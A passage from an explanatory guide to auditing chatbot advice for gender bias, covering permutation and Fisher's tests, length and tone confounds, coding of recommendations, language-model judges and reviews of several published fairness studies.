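For this shuffle, the auditor has to compute T from the answers to all wordings together. Averaging a separate T for each wording would not work, because swapping the two labels within a wording leaves its T unchanged. A measure with a direction, such as the share of men advised to negotiate minus the share of women, also works. If the share is higher for men by the same amount in all ten wordings, only the real labelling and the one with every pair of labels swapped give a difference that large in either direction,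 and the p-value is 0.002.

The auditor could also shuffle individual answers within each wording, which validly tests whether the swap changed the answers to those wordings. With enough answers, though, almost any one-word edit will produce a statistically significant difference, for the reasons given in the discussion of baselines. Exchanging whole wordings tests whether the difference is consistent enough to expect in wordings the auditor didn't try.

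A similar exchange of labels can test whether swapping the gender changes the answers more than paraphrasing the prompt does. For each of ten wordings, the auditor collects answers to a prompt describing a man, its gender-swapped version and a matched paraphrase that still describes a man. The auditor then computes T twice, to measure how far the swap and the paraphrase each moved the answers from those to the original prompt. If gender adds nothing to the effect of rewording, the labels "swap" and "paraphrase" are interchangeable within each wording. The auditor averages the difference between the two Ts over the ten wordings, then recomputes that average for all 1,024 ways of exchanging the labels. If the swap moved the answers further in all ten wordings, the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

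## Measuring length, tone and the recommendations given

A permutation test on distances can show that women and men get different answers, but not what the difference is or whom it favours. The gap T is the same whether the model more often advises men or women to negotiate. To find the direction, the auditor has to score each answer on a specific feature, such as length, tone or whether it recommends negotiating, and compare women's scores with men's.

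Testing one feature can also detect a difference that an overall distance misses. Suppose the auditor records which of 20 pieces of advice each answer contains. The model recommends negotiating to 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women, while the other 19 pieces of advice each appear independently in about half of the answers for both genders. With 50 answers per gender, a test on negotiating alone detects the gap a little under half of the time. If the distance between two answers is the number of pieces of advice on which they disagree, the permutation test on T detects the gap only about 16 percent of the time, because the other 19 add noise. However, testing a single feature misses differences in all the others, so an audit that counts only "negotiate" would not reveal that women get more advice about childcare.

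### Testing a yes-or-no feature

Suppose "negotiate" appears in 9 of 10 answers to men and 5 of 10 answers to women. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14 for this gap of 40 percentage points, so it could still be sampling noise.

Fisher's test is a permutation test for yes-or-no features. Of the 20 answers, 14 mention negotiating, and there are 184,756 ways to label ten of the 20 "man". The men's group gets 9 of the 14 mentions in 12,012 of these labellings and 10 in another 1,001, which together make up 7 percent of the total. Another 7 percent favour women by at least as much, so chance alone produces a gap at least this large 14 percent of the time.

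With 45 of 50 answers to men and 25 of 50 to women, the gap is still 40 points, but the p-value falls to about 0.00002. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 24 to 56 points. The auditor can therefore be confident that the gap is real, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Length

The auditor should measure length first because it affects most other features. It is worth counting both words and separate suggestions, since a long answer may just explain one suggestion thoroughly. For either count, the auditor can use the average for men minus the average for women as the test statistic and shuffle the labels as before.

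Suppose each sentence has a 5 percent chance of mentioning negotiation, regardless of the user's gender. A 10-sentence answer will mention it 40 percent of the time, and a 15-sentence answer 54 percent of the time. If men get longer answers, they will read about negotiation more often, which is a real difference for users. The cause is the length of the answers, but an auditor who counted only "negotiate" might conclude that the model associates salary negotiation with men.

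Length also distorts other measures. A longer answer contains more distinct words in total but usually fewer per 100 words, because it repeats more of them. Extra claims lower the similarity score in FiSCo's main setting, as the added salary paragraph did earlier. A sentiment total, which is the sum of all the sentence scores, rises with every mildly positive sentence.

Averaging sentiment scores removes this simple effect, but tone scores can still depend on length. In *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had four models write summaries of care records, with a limit of between 50 and 300 tokens or no limit. Summaries with no limit scored 0.045 higher than the shortest ones on one measure of tone (Regard) and 0.084 lower on another (SiEBERT). In Gemma, the model with the clearest gender differences, women's and men's summaries differed by only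 0.007 and 0.042 on these measures. A difference in length could therefore easily produce a gap as large as the one attributed to gender.

Dividing counts by the number of words corrects for length but can mislead. If a man's answer repeats everything in a woman's and adds a paragraph on another topic, his rate per 100 words will be lower for all the shared advice. Similarly, if gender affects length, a regression that controls for length removes part of gender's effect and describes only how answers of equal length differ. It is best to report the raw counts, the rates and the difference in length together.

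### Tone

Auditors measure tone in several ways. Sentiment models classify a text as positive or negative. Regard, a related model, scores how favourably a text portrays a person or group. Word lists such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) count words in categories such as emotion, power or achievement. People or other language models can also rate how warm, hesitant or direct an answer is. The next section covers models as judges.

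Most of these tools work poorly on chatbot advice, because nearly all of it is polite and encouraging. A sentiment model would probably label both "Congratulations! You've earned this, so ask for $93,000" and "Congratulations! What a lovely offer, enjoy the new job" as positive. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, where tone varies far more. Regard suits descriptions of people, but an answer about a job offer may hardly describe the user.

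Word lists can compare more specific qualities, but they ignore context. "Take the risk" and "there is little risk" both count as one mention of risk. Words that signal hesitation are also ambiguous. In "you could ask for $93,000", "could" weakens the advice, while in "the employer could refuse" it describes a possible outcome. An auditor checking whether women get weaker advice should look only at the sentences that recommend something and grade the strength of each one, for example as "should", "could" or "only if you feel comfortable".

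If nearly every answer gets 4 or 5 out of 5 for warmth, there is little room for a gender difference to show. Asking raters which of two answers is warmer avoids this problem, provided the answers don't reveal the user's gender.

A measure of tone, like a distance measure, can give different scores just because the gender changes. Before analysing any summaries, Rickman scored male and female versions of the original care records, which differed only in gender. He dropped a sentiment model based on DistilBERT because it gave the two versions significantly different scores. The other two measures, Regard and SiEBERT, passed this check, but their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, so they can't both be good measures of the same tone.

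Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used word lists in an early, large-scale study of generated job-interview answers, *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude model one of 70 popular names for the applicant, one of 60 jobs and one of five common interview questions, then compared the answers on 51 LIWC dimensions. Answers written for men had more words and longer sentences, and scored higher on dimensions such as power and achievement. Answers written for women contained more emotion and more references to people. The models tended to describe strengths even when asked about the applicant's weaknesses, which shows how uniformly positive such texts can be.

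The design averages out sampling noise over many names, jobs and questions instead of estimating it from repeated answers to one prompt. Comparing 51 dimensions across three models and five questions takes 765 tests, of which about 38 would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. However, Kong and colleagues found that most dimensions leaned the same way across models and questions, which would rarely happen by chance. This is fairly good evidence of a gender difference in these older models, but the texts were written on behalf of applicants, not as advice to them.

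Tone can also differ when the user doesn't state a gender. Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, in *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, gave ChatGPT only the user's profession. ChatGPT gave people in stereotypically feminine professions less risky financial advice, in a simpler and more patronising tone. However, professions also differ in pay and job security, which could justify more cautious advice. Comparing men and women within the same profession would separate the effect of gender from the effects of pay and job security.

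### Tone and content in summaries of care records

Rickman's study shows why an auditor needs to measure content as well as tone. He used Llama 3 to produce gender-swapped versions of social workers' descriptions of older people receiving care in London. He excluded cases that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs. Llama 3, Gemma and two older models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at the six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

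Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than its summaries of men on both tone measures. Rickman also counted words from four themes and found that health problems came up less often in the summaries of women. The more positive tone therefore does not by itself show that Gemma treated women better.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
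| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

The first three differences in Gemma were significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those in Llama 3 were. Gemma's summaries of men contained 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health. The count of subjective language was almost the same for both genders. If longer summaries of men had produced the gaps in health words, that count should have been higher for men too.

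In its summaries, Gemma used "disabled" (18 times versus 1), "unable" (373 versus 276) and "complex" (167 versus 105) more often for men than for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times versus 478), often to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. Such a sentence is positive in tone, but it could lead a care manager to underestimate her needs.

The largest difference was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma often began women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while men's summaries were more likely to start with the man. Because most summaries had a maximum length, these openings may have left less room for details about women's health.

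Rickman didn't send the same version of a record to a model repeatedly under identical settings. The six summaries of each version had different maximum lengths, so averaging them removes some of the sampling noise but doesn't measure it. The Llama 3 results partly make up for the missing baseline, because the same procedure found no significant gender difference on any measure and so doesn't produce differences in every model. Tests on about 400 synthetic care notes gave similar results, with differences in Gemma and none in Llama 3. Both results are good reasons to think the Gemma differences are more than noise, but a same-prompt baseline for Gemma would be better evidence.

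One of BART's summaries ended by saying that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", while the man's summary left this out. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which wasn't a significant difference. If each of the 17 mentions were equally likely to appear for either gender, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14 percent of the time. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care worker. That is a good reason to test the word with more samples, but it doesn't show that gender caused the difference.

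### Coding the recommendations

In most advice, what matters most is what the answer tells the user to do. Searching for words is a crude way to measure this, since "there is no need to negotiate" also contains "negotiate". A better method is to write down a set of coding rules and apply them to every answer. For the job-offer audit, the rules might record

- whether the answer recommends asking for more money, advises against it, or doesn't mention it
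- the salary it suggests
- the other terms it suggests raising, such as flexible hours or shares in the company
- the people or services it refers the user to.

The auditor should mask the user's gender before a person or model applies the rules. If two coders label some of the answers independently, their agreement shows how reliable the rules are. Coding errors that are equally common for both genders make a gap look smaller. If the coder misses 10 percent of the recommendations to negotiate and wrongly finds one in 10 percent of the other answers, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16 on average. Errors that are more common for one gender can create a gap where none exists.

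The categories need enough detail to capture differences in quality. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias Dataset*, a 2026 audit of financial advice, found that men got more complex tax and estate planning, including trusts, while women got narrower tips on saving tax. A rule that recorded only whether an answer discussed tax could have missed this difference.

In the first of their two experiments, Born and colleagues coded open-ended negotiation advice. They sent 6,000 queries that stated the user's gender and extracted 139,151 mentions of employment terms, about 23 per answer. They grouped these using rules, embeddings and manual checks. Answers to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of the mentions of parental leave, while answers to men contained 61 percent of the mentions of stock options and equity.

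These percentages are shares of all mentions, so they don't show how often a recommendation appears. An 80–20 split could mean that childcare came up in 80 percent of answers to women and 20 percent of answers to men, or in 4 percent and 1 percent. The ratio is the same, but the first case would affect many users and the second very few. An audit should report how many answers to each gender contain the recommendation.

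Investment advice can be coded as a percentage. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, and kept 952 responses. For the gender test, they randomly inserted "I am a man" or "I am a woman" into the 83 percent of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 answered in ordinary text, and a second model converted each answer into numbers for saving and investment.

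Calling the user a woman lowered the recommended share of diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15. Requests written by women led to a share 0.96 points lower than requests written by men, regardless of the label. Without the random labels, an auditor might have attributed the combined difference of 1.5 points to the model, nearly three times the effect of the label. The simulation sampled many answers by reusing requests many times with new labels and financial details, but it didn't use exact repeats to measure the noise.

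The same study also shows that a non-significant result may not rule out a substantial effect. The label's estimated effect on the saving rate was −1.76 points, larger than its effect on stock funds, but the standard error was 1.64. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 points, which would be a substantial effect, to +1.5 points, and it includes zero.

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, changed only "man" to "woman" in requests to 33 models and found a gap of 1.8 points in the share they recommended putting in stock funds. Giving the models more information about the investor reduced the gap but didn't remove it. This may help explain why Choukhmane and colleagues found a smaller effect in their study, where people described their own finances. The two studies also used different models and outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

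### Comparing sums of money

Models tend to suggest round numbers for salaries. In the ChatGPT audit by Geiger and colleagues, most recommendations were multiples of $5,000. When users gave their pronouns, GPT-4o's median recommendation was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", but the averages differed by only $809. For GPT-4 Turbo, the medians were the same and the averages differed by $1,324. With such rounded amounts, the median can jump by $5,000 when only a few answers change, and it can also stay the same when many change. The auditor should therefore compare averages and show how often each amount occurred.

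Geiger and colleagues sent each prompt 13 times. When the prompt came from the applicant, all four versions of ChatGPT recommended higher salaries for "he" than for "she", by about $1,000 on average, but none showed a significant gap when it came from the employer. The largest gap between any pronoun conditions, $3,936, was between applicants who wrote "My pronouns are they/them" and applicants who left out the sentence about pronouns. Adding that sentence may affect the answer, so comparing prompts with and without it doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

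How an auditor handles refusals and ranges can also affect the results. Geiger and colleagues excluded answers without a dollar figure and replaced each range with its average. The oldest model version gave no figure in 2.8 percent of its answers to applicants, and the others almost always gave one. If a model refused women more often than men, excluding the refusals would hide that difference, so the auditor should compare refusal rates before comparing amounts.

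Averaging the two ends of a suggested salary range discards its width. Born and colleagues measured the width separately and found that all four models in their second experiment suggested wider ranges to men. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average width was $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. They interpret the wider ranges as encouraging men to be more flexible, but the difference may partly follow from men's higher targets. A range of 15 percent either side of the target is wider in dollars when the target is higher, so dividing the width by the target would help check this.

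Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, also resampled. They asked four models, all now old, what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields. They collected 30 answers for each combination of job and user description at a temperature of 0.6, then compared the sets of answers with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the amounts and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

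The 28 percent covers all 400 comparisons, only 40 of which were about gender, so it isn't a rate of gender bias. For each job and model, one comparison was between men and women, six were between ethnic groups and three were between types of migrant. The study reports lower salaries for women in several cases, but an auditor would need the results of the 40 gender comparisons to judge how common this was. The models also had to reply with a single dollar figure, so the study can't show whether their reasons or other advice would have differed between men and women.

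### Comparing ranked lists

Some answers list their recommendations in order, and users may act only on the first few. The auditor can compare each item's average position, or the share of answers that put it in the top three. In free text, some answers may leave an item out, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether to count a missing item as last place or to analyse its presence and position separately.

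Born and colleagues avoided missing items in their second experiment by giving the models a fixed list of 25 employment terms to rank. They sampled each of the four models repeatedly, with 20,000 queries per model. Remote or hybrid work had the largest difference in women's favour, with an odds ratio of 2.32, so if a man's list had an even chance of placing it above a certain rank, a woman's list would have about a 70 percent chance. Stock options and equity had the largest difference in men's favour, with an odds ratio of 0.61.

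Of the 25 terms, 24 showed a significant gender difference, but these findings aren't independent, because moving one term up a list pushes others down. If a model moved only remote work and parental leave up for women, most other terms would rank slightly higher for men, and with 80,000 queries even such small shifts could be significant. The direction of the differences is more informative. A group of 500 US adults rated how strongly each term was associated with breadwinners or caregivers, and the models' rankings for men and women followed these ratings closely. The rank correlation between a term's association with caregiving and its priority for men was −0.71.

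### Finding features in one half of the data and testing them in the other

Reading the answers is a good way to find unexpected differences, but testing a feature on the same answers that suggested it produces misleading p-values. Suppose an auditor has 50 answers per gender and notices 40 features, each of which appears independently in about half of the answers. Even if gender affects none of them, the largest gap between genders will typically be about 24 percentage points. Fisher's test on that feature alone would give a p-value of about 0.03. This p-value is misleading even if the auditor reports only one test, because the auditor in effect compared all 40 features to choose which one to test.

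To avoid testing a pattern on the same answers that suggested it, the auditor can split the answers at random before reading any of them. The auditor can read the first half with the genders visible, count words, try different measures and choose promising features. The auditor then writes down the coding rules, the expected direction and the statistical test, and applies them once to the second half. If the audit uses several wordings or names, all the answers for a given wording or name should go into the same half. Otherwise a quirk of one name could appear in both halves and be mistaken for a confirmed gender difference.

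The auditor can also train a simple classifier on the discovery half to predict the user's gender from the masked answers. If it does significantly better than guessing on the second half, the answers differ by gender in some way, and the words the classifier relies on may suggest how. Those words are new candidates, so the auditor needs a further set of answers to test them individually.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. With 25 answers per gender left for the test, the chance of detecting a gap between 70 and 50 percent falls from a little under half to about one in five. Since answers are usually easy to generate, it is often better to use all the existing ones for discovery and collect new ones for the test. The size of the difference should also be estimated from the new answers, because chance tends to have exaggerated the gaps that stand out during discovery.

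Several of these studies kept discovery and testing at least partly separate. Rickman chose his four themes from the original records, so the differences between the summaries couldn't influence the choice. Sorokovikova and colleagues combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee", then collected new answers for both. The expatriate got significantly higher recommendations in 35 of 40 comparisons. This confirms a difference between the two combinations, but it can't show how much of it is due to gender.

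Born and colleagues did the most to confirm their findings. They drew a list of employment terms from an open-ended first experiment, then registered their hypotheses before running a second. The second experiment asked the models to rank that fixed list instead of writing advice, so it confirms that they prioritise the terms differently for men and women. It does not confirm that they mention childcare more often to women in free text. Testing that would require a new set of open-ended answers, coded with the rules from the first experiment.

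## Using a language model to judge the differences

Coding recommendations by hand is slow when an audit has thousands of answers, so auditors often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the answers and instructions on what to compare. It can detect that one answer says "you should negotiate" and the other "you could negotiate", a difference that barely changes the answers' embeddings. But judges make errors, some of which depend on the user's gender, so the auditor has to measure them before relying on the results.

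### Four tasks for a judge

| Task | Question about the job-offer answers | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Do these two answers give materially different advice? | How often the advice differs, but not whom it favours |
| Comparison | Which answer encourages negotiating more, or neither? | The direction of a difference |
| Separate rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | An average score for each gender |
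| Description | How do these two sets of answers differ? | Features to test on other answers |

When a language model labels pairs of answers as the same or different, its "different" labels include all the differences caused by sampling noise. The auditor therefore has to take the rate of "different" labels for pairs of answers to different genders and subtract the rate for pairs of answers to the same gender, as *Counter-GAP* does.

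In a comparison, random differences favour each gender equally often and cancel out on average. In the earlier example, a model recommends negotiating to 72 percent of men and 50 percent of women. A perfect judge would find the man's answer more encouraging in 36 percent of pairs and the woman's in 14 percent, a gap of 22 points. Same-or-different verdicts would leave a gap of only about 5 points after the subtraction. Comparisons are therefore much better at detecting a small, consistent advantage, though they miss differences that favour men on some prompts and women on others.

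Rating each answer separately keeps the order of the answers from affecting the ratings, but chatbot answers tend to get similar, high marks. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate answers to 100,000 chats on nine criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The average ratings for male and female names differed by less than 0.1 percent, which wasn't significant. Side-by-side comparisons by the same judge showed small differences in style.

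Descriptions can suggest differences the auditor didn't expect. But a judge can usually list some differences between any two sets of texts, so each one is only a hypothesis until the auditor tests it.

### Setting up the comparison

The judge's prompt shouldn't reveal which answer went to the woman. When Eloundou and colleagues included this information, the judge classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. Names in the answers caused the same problem, so they replaced them with a placeholder. In the job-offer audit, the auditor should also remove "woman" or "man" from the copy of the user's message that the judge receives.

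Hiding gender from the judge makes it harder to tell whether a difference is warranted. When comparing two answers about abdominal pain, the judge can't take into account that only one of the patients could be pregnant. The auditor can handle this in two steps. A judge first identifies material differences with the genders hidden, and then a person or second judge is given the genders and decides whether they justify the differences.

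Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare texts addressed to women and men, then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. The scores were consistent only 75 percent of the time for personal messages and 81 percent for political arguments. The auditor should therefore run every pair in both orders, choosing at random which to run first.

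Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position. Eloundou and colleagues used a stricter rule. For each text, and for "neither", they took the lower of the judge's probabilities in the two orders, then rescaled the three values to add up to one. Suppose the judge gives 70 percent to the first answer, 10 percent to the second and 20 percent to neither, whichever text comes first. Plain averaging gives each text 40 percent and "neither" 20 percent. The stricter rule gives each text 25 percent and "neither" 50 percent, which better reflects how little the verdict depended on the texts. Eloundou and colleagues found that other ways of combining the two orders gave similar overall results.

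The judge's instructions should allow the verdict "no material difference" and explain what counts as material. Otherwise the judge may almost always pick a winner, like the judge in the next section, which picked one in 93 to 100 percent of pairs. For the job-offer audit, a different recommendation, salary or warning could count as material, but the same advice in another order would not.

Repeating a judgment reduces the judge's own randomness, but it doesn't remove systematic error or the sampling noise in the answers. If the judge's randomness and the sampling noise contribute equally to the variance of a verdict, judging every pair twice lowers the variance of the average by 25 percent, while judging twice as many pairs once each lowers it by 50 percent. New pairs are therefore the better use of extra judge calls, as long as generating more answers takes little compute.

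Finally, the auditor should mix in placebo pairs, some with two answers to the woman's prompt and others with two answers to the man's. These need the same format and masking as the gender swaps so that the judge can't recognise them. They add little to the cost. Pauli and colleagues paid about $1.15 to $1.30 to have GPT-4o judge 150 pairs of short messages in both orders.

### OpenAI's study of names in real chats

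Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. ChatGPT can retain a name from an earlier conversation, and at the time of the study it had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of a user's chats.

The researchers took the first message from real chats and excluded those that revealed the user's name, gender or race. They then had a model answer each message twice, once with a stored profile giving a woman's name, such as "My name is Ashley", and once with a man's name. They used 15 female and 15 male names, the most common in US birth records for 1960 to 2023 among names that belonged almost entirely to one gender. GPT-4o sorted about a million messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice, and excluded the roughly two thirds that fitted none. The study covered six OpenAI models, all now old.

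One message from a public dataset asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time with the name Anthony, but split its answers almost evenly between the two subjects with the name Ashley.

GPT-4o also served as the judge. It received the user's message and both answers, without the names, and chose one of three verdicts:

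- giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype
- giving the first answer to a man and the second to a woman would be a harmful stereotype
- neither would be a harmful stereotype.

The researchers then checked which answer had actually gone to which gender. The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the assignment matched the harmful stereotype, and the reverse rate is the share in which it was the opposite. Their measure of bias is the forward rate minus the reverse rate.

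The study subtracts the reverse rate from the forward rate to account for sampling noise, since chance alone produces as many reversed stereotypes as matching ones. If Ashley got education projects half of the time and Anthony 5 percent of the time, the forward rate would be 47.5 percent and the reverse rate 2.5 percent. The difference of 45 points equals the gap between the two names' chances of getting education projects.

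The subtraction removes sampling noise only on average, so an audit still needs a confidence interval. The subtraction also can't separate gender from other traits associated with the names, such as age.

Refusals added so much noise that Eloundou and colleagues analysed them separately. The judge often rated a pair as harmful when the model had refused one name and not the other, even if both genders had the same refusal rate. Suppose 1 percent of answers are refusals, and the judge rates every pair with exactly one refusal as a stereotype in one direction or the other. It would then take more than 80,000 pairs to detect a net stereotype rate of 0.1 percent, two standard errors from zero. Without refusals, about 5,000 pairs would be enough if the forward rate were 0.11 percent and the reverse rate 0.01 percent. The researchers also compared refusal rates between genders, because removing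 the refusals would have hidden any difference there.

### The rates the study found

For GPT-4o mini, the main model in the study, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was less than 1 percent in every domain. Story writing had the highest rate of any task, reaching roughly 2 percent in GPT-3.5, the oldest model. In 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, rates after the final stages of training were about a fifth of what they were before.

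Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its forward rate. Sampling noise alone would have made the two roughly equal, so this is strong evidence that the names influenced the answers. But the judge may have exaggerated the imbalance in some tasks. The study describes replacing names in the answers but not pronouns, and the judge reported more female pronouns in recommendation letters for women. Some answers therefore probably revealed the user's gender, which could have biased the judge, since it had already overreacted to visible names. This bias is unlikely to matter much for tasks such as debugging code.

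Gender could affect advice more than the low average suggests, because many chats leave little room for a gender stereotype and the judge checked only for harmful ones. It would probably have accepted a suggested salary of $93,000 for a man and $91,000 for a woman, even though an average gap of that size would match some of those that Born and colleagues found.

### Agreement with human raters

Eloundou and colleagues tested the judge on about 50 pairs of answers for gender and 50 for each of three racial comparisons. Forty people rated each pair. The table shows the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating, along with results for some alternative judges.

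| Judge | Gender | Asian–White | Black–White | Hispanic–White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o also agreed with people about the direction of the stereotype in 90 percent of the gender pairs, compared with 68 percent of the Asian pairs, 74 percent of the Black pairs and 42 percent of the Hispanic pairs. A model that judges gender well may therefore judge another attribute poorly. The choice of model matters too, since the smallest Llama model judged gender poorly on the same task.

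The gender correlation is high but probably overstates agreement on ordinary chats. The researchers favoured short texts and used a stratified sample, apparently to cover the judge's whole range of ratings. Strong stereotypes are easier to agree on than the borderline cases an audit is likely to produce. Averaging 40 people's ratings also hides how much they disagreed.

### Describing differences and then testing them

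To find differences other than harmful stereotypes, Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven messages at a time, each with an answer to a woman and an answer to a man. They labelled the sources "Model A" and "Model B" so that the judge wouldn't know the comparison was about gender. GPT-4o listed differences that occurred more than once, using at most six words for each. It then turned them into questions such as "Which model uses simpler language?" and merged similar ones. Finally, it answered each question for every pair of answers, once with the pair in each order. The researchers kept the differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

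In 100,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini, the judge rated the answer given to the woman as the simpler explanation 53 percent of the time, and the answer given to the man as more technical equally often. A rate of 50 percent would mean no difference. In career advice, women got the friendlier tone in 53.5 percent of comparisons, and men got more advice on long-term planning in 51.7 percent.

The standard error for 100,000 comparisons is at most 0.16 percentage points, so a result of 53 percent is about 19 standard errors from 50. Sampling noise can't explain that difference, but it is less certain that people would notice it, because the judge's ratings of features such as simple language correlated only weakly with human ratings.

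The procedure tests features on the same collection of answers that suggested them. This hardly matters if the judge used only a small part of the 100,000 pairs to propose its questions. In an audit with 50 answers per gender, the auditor should collect new answers for the test.

### Persuasive messages addressed to men and women

Pauli and colleagues studied how models write to a man or a woman on someone else's behalf. They asked for texts such as a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, using 150 requests for messages and 150 for political arguments. GPT-4o, as the judge, compared each pair of texts on 19 categories of persuasive language, scoring each category from −3 to 3.

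The texts for women were more affectionate, polite and emotional, while those for men were more direct and focused on goals. For example, Llama 3.3 urged a brother to learn a language because it could be a "game-changer" for their careers, and a sister because they would spend "quality time" together. The pattern appeared in all 13 models for messages and in all ten models analysed for arguments. The researchers excluded GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from the arguments because these models often refused. GPT-5 refused 85 percent of the requests aimed at women and 69 percent of those aimed at men, a gender difference that the analysis of persuasive style leaves out.

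To check the judge, Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B and scored Llama 3.3's texts again. The rank correlation between the two judges' results was 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. In another check, they kept GPT-4o as the judge but replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the texts with neutral ones, which gave a correlation of 0.99 for both messages and arguments.

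These correlations compare the average scores for the 19 categories, so they don't measure how well the judges agreed on individual pairs. The 0.99 for messages is almost guaranteed, because only 11 to 13 percent contained gendered words. The result for arguments is better evidence, since 98 percent of those for women and 73 percent of those for men contained such words. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so it would still be 1 if gendered words had doubled every difference.

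Human annotators agreed with the judge on the overall pattern, choosing the texts for women as warmer and those for men as more practical significantly more often than the reverse. They often disagreed with one another on individual pairs, with agreement as low as 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge can therefore measure a real average tendency even when its verdict on a single pair means little.

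The study has no same-prompt baseline. For each category, it tests whether the differences over 150 requests are symmetric around zero. This accounts for sampling noise, which should favour each gender equally often. The study also calculates a total gender gap for each model by adding up the absolute values of the 19 average differences, but noise makes this total positive even if gender has no effect. If the scores in each category had a standard deviation of 1, noise alone would produce a total of about 1.2. Judging placebo pairs would have shown the actual total produced by noise.

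Two features of the design probably made the differences larger. The models' instructions said that they knew how to persuade "different target groups", which encourages them to adapt to the recipient's gender. The judge's instructions said to avoid a score of zero where possible, which gives small differences more weight. That shouldn't consistently shift the scores toward one gender, though, if the judge sees each pair in both orders and the text doesn't reveal the recipient's gender.

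### Searching for questions that produce bias

Most real chats show little gender bias, so Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a system that searches for questions that elicit it. GPT-5 mini writes questions in which the user's gender can change, and a target model answers each version three times. A judge, also GPT-5 mini, scores all six answers together. The system keeps the questions that elicit the most bias, rewrites others and explores new topics. In one question, the user requested an email proposing how to divide a company among three founders. Grok 4 suggested 40 percent for a male founder but an equal share of 33 percent for a female one.

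The judge gives four scores. Bias runs from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). Relevance, also from 1 to 5, measures how far the difference is relevant to the question. Acknowledgment, on the same scale, measures how openly the answers discuss the bias, because judges tend to confuse describing a stereotype with applying it. Refusal, from 0 to 1, records whether the bias comes from refusing one gender. The scores combine into

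fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgment/5) × (1 − refusal/2).

The system saves questions whose fitness is above 1.8. If men and women got very different salary advice, the scores might be 4 for bias, 1 for relevance, 1 for acknowledgment and 0 for refusal, which gives a fitness of 2.56. If the model mentioned pregnancy when answering a woman's question about abdominal pain, relevance would be 5 and fitness would be 0.

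Scoring relevance is better than treating every difference as a fault, but multiplying the scores can hide serious bias where gender is partly relevant. With a bias of 5, a relevance of 3 and an acknowledgment of 1, the fitness is 1.6, so the system would discard the question. Some medical questions could get similar scores. Relevance also depends partly on values, and the auditor should state those values in the judge's instructions instead of leaving them to the model.

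After removing duplicates and poor questions by hand, Staab and colleagues had 145 questions about gender, which they gave to nine other models. Average bias scores ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B. When names replaced stated attributes such as gender, race or religion, average fitness fell by about 40 percent. Eloundou and colleagues made a similar comparison and write that stating the user's gender led to lower stereotype ratings than names did. The axes of their plot suggest the opposite, with ratings of up to about 0.7 percent for stated gender and 0.25 percent for names.

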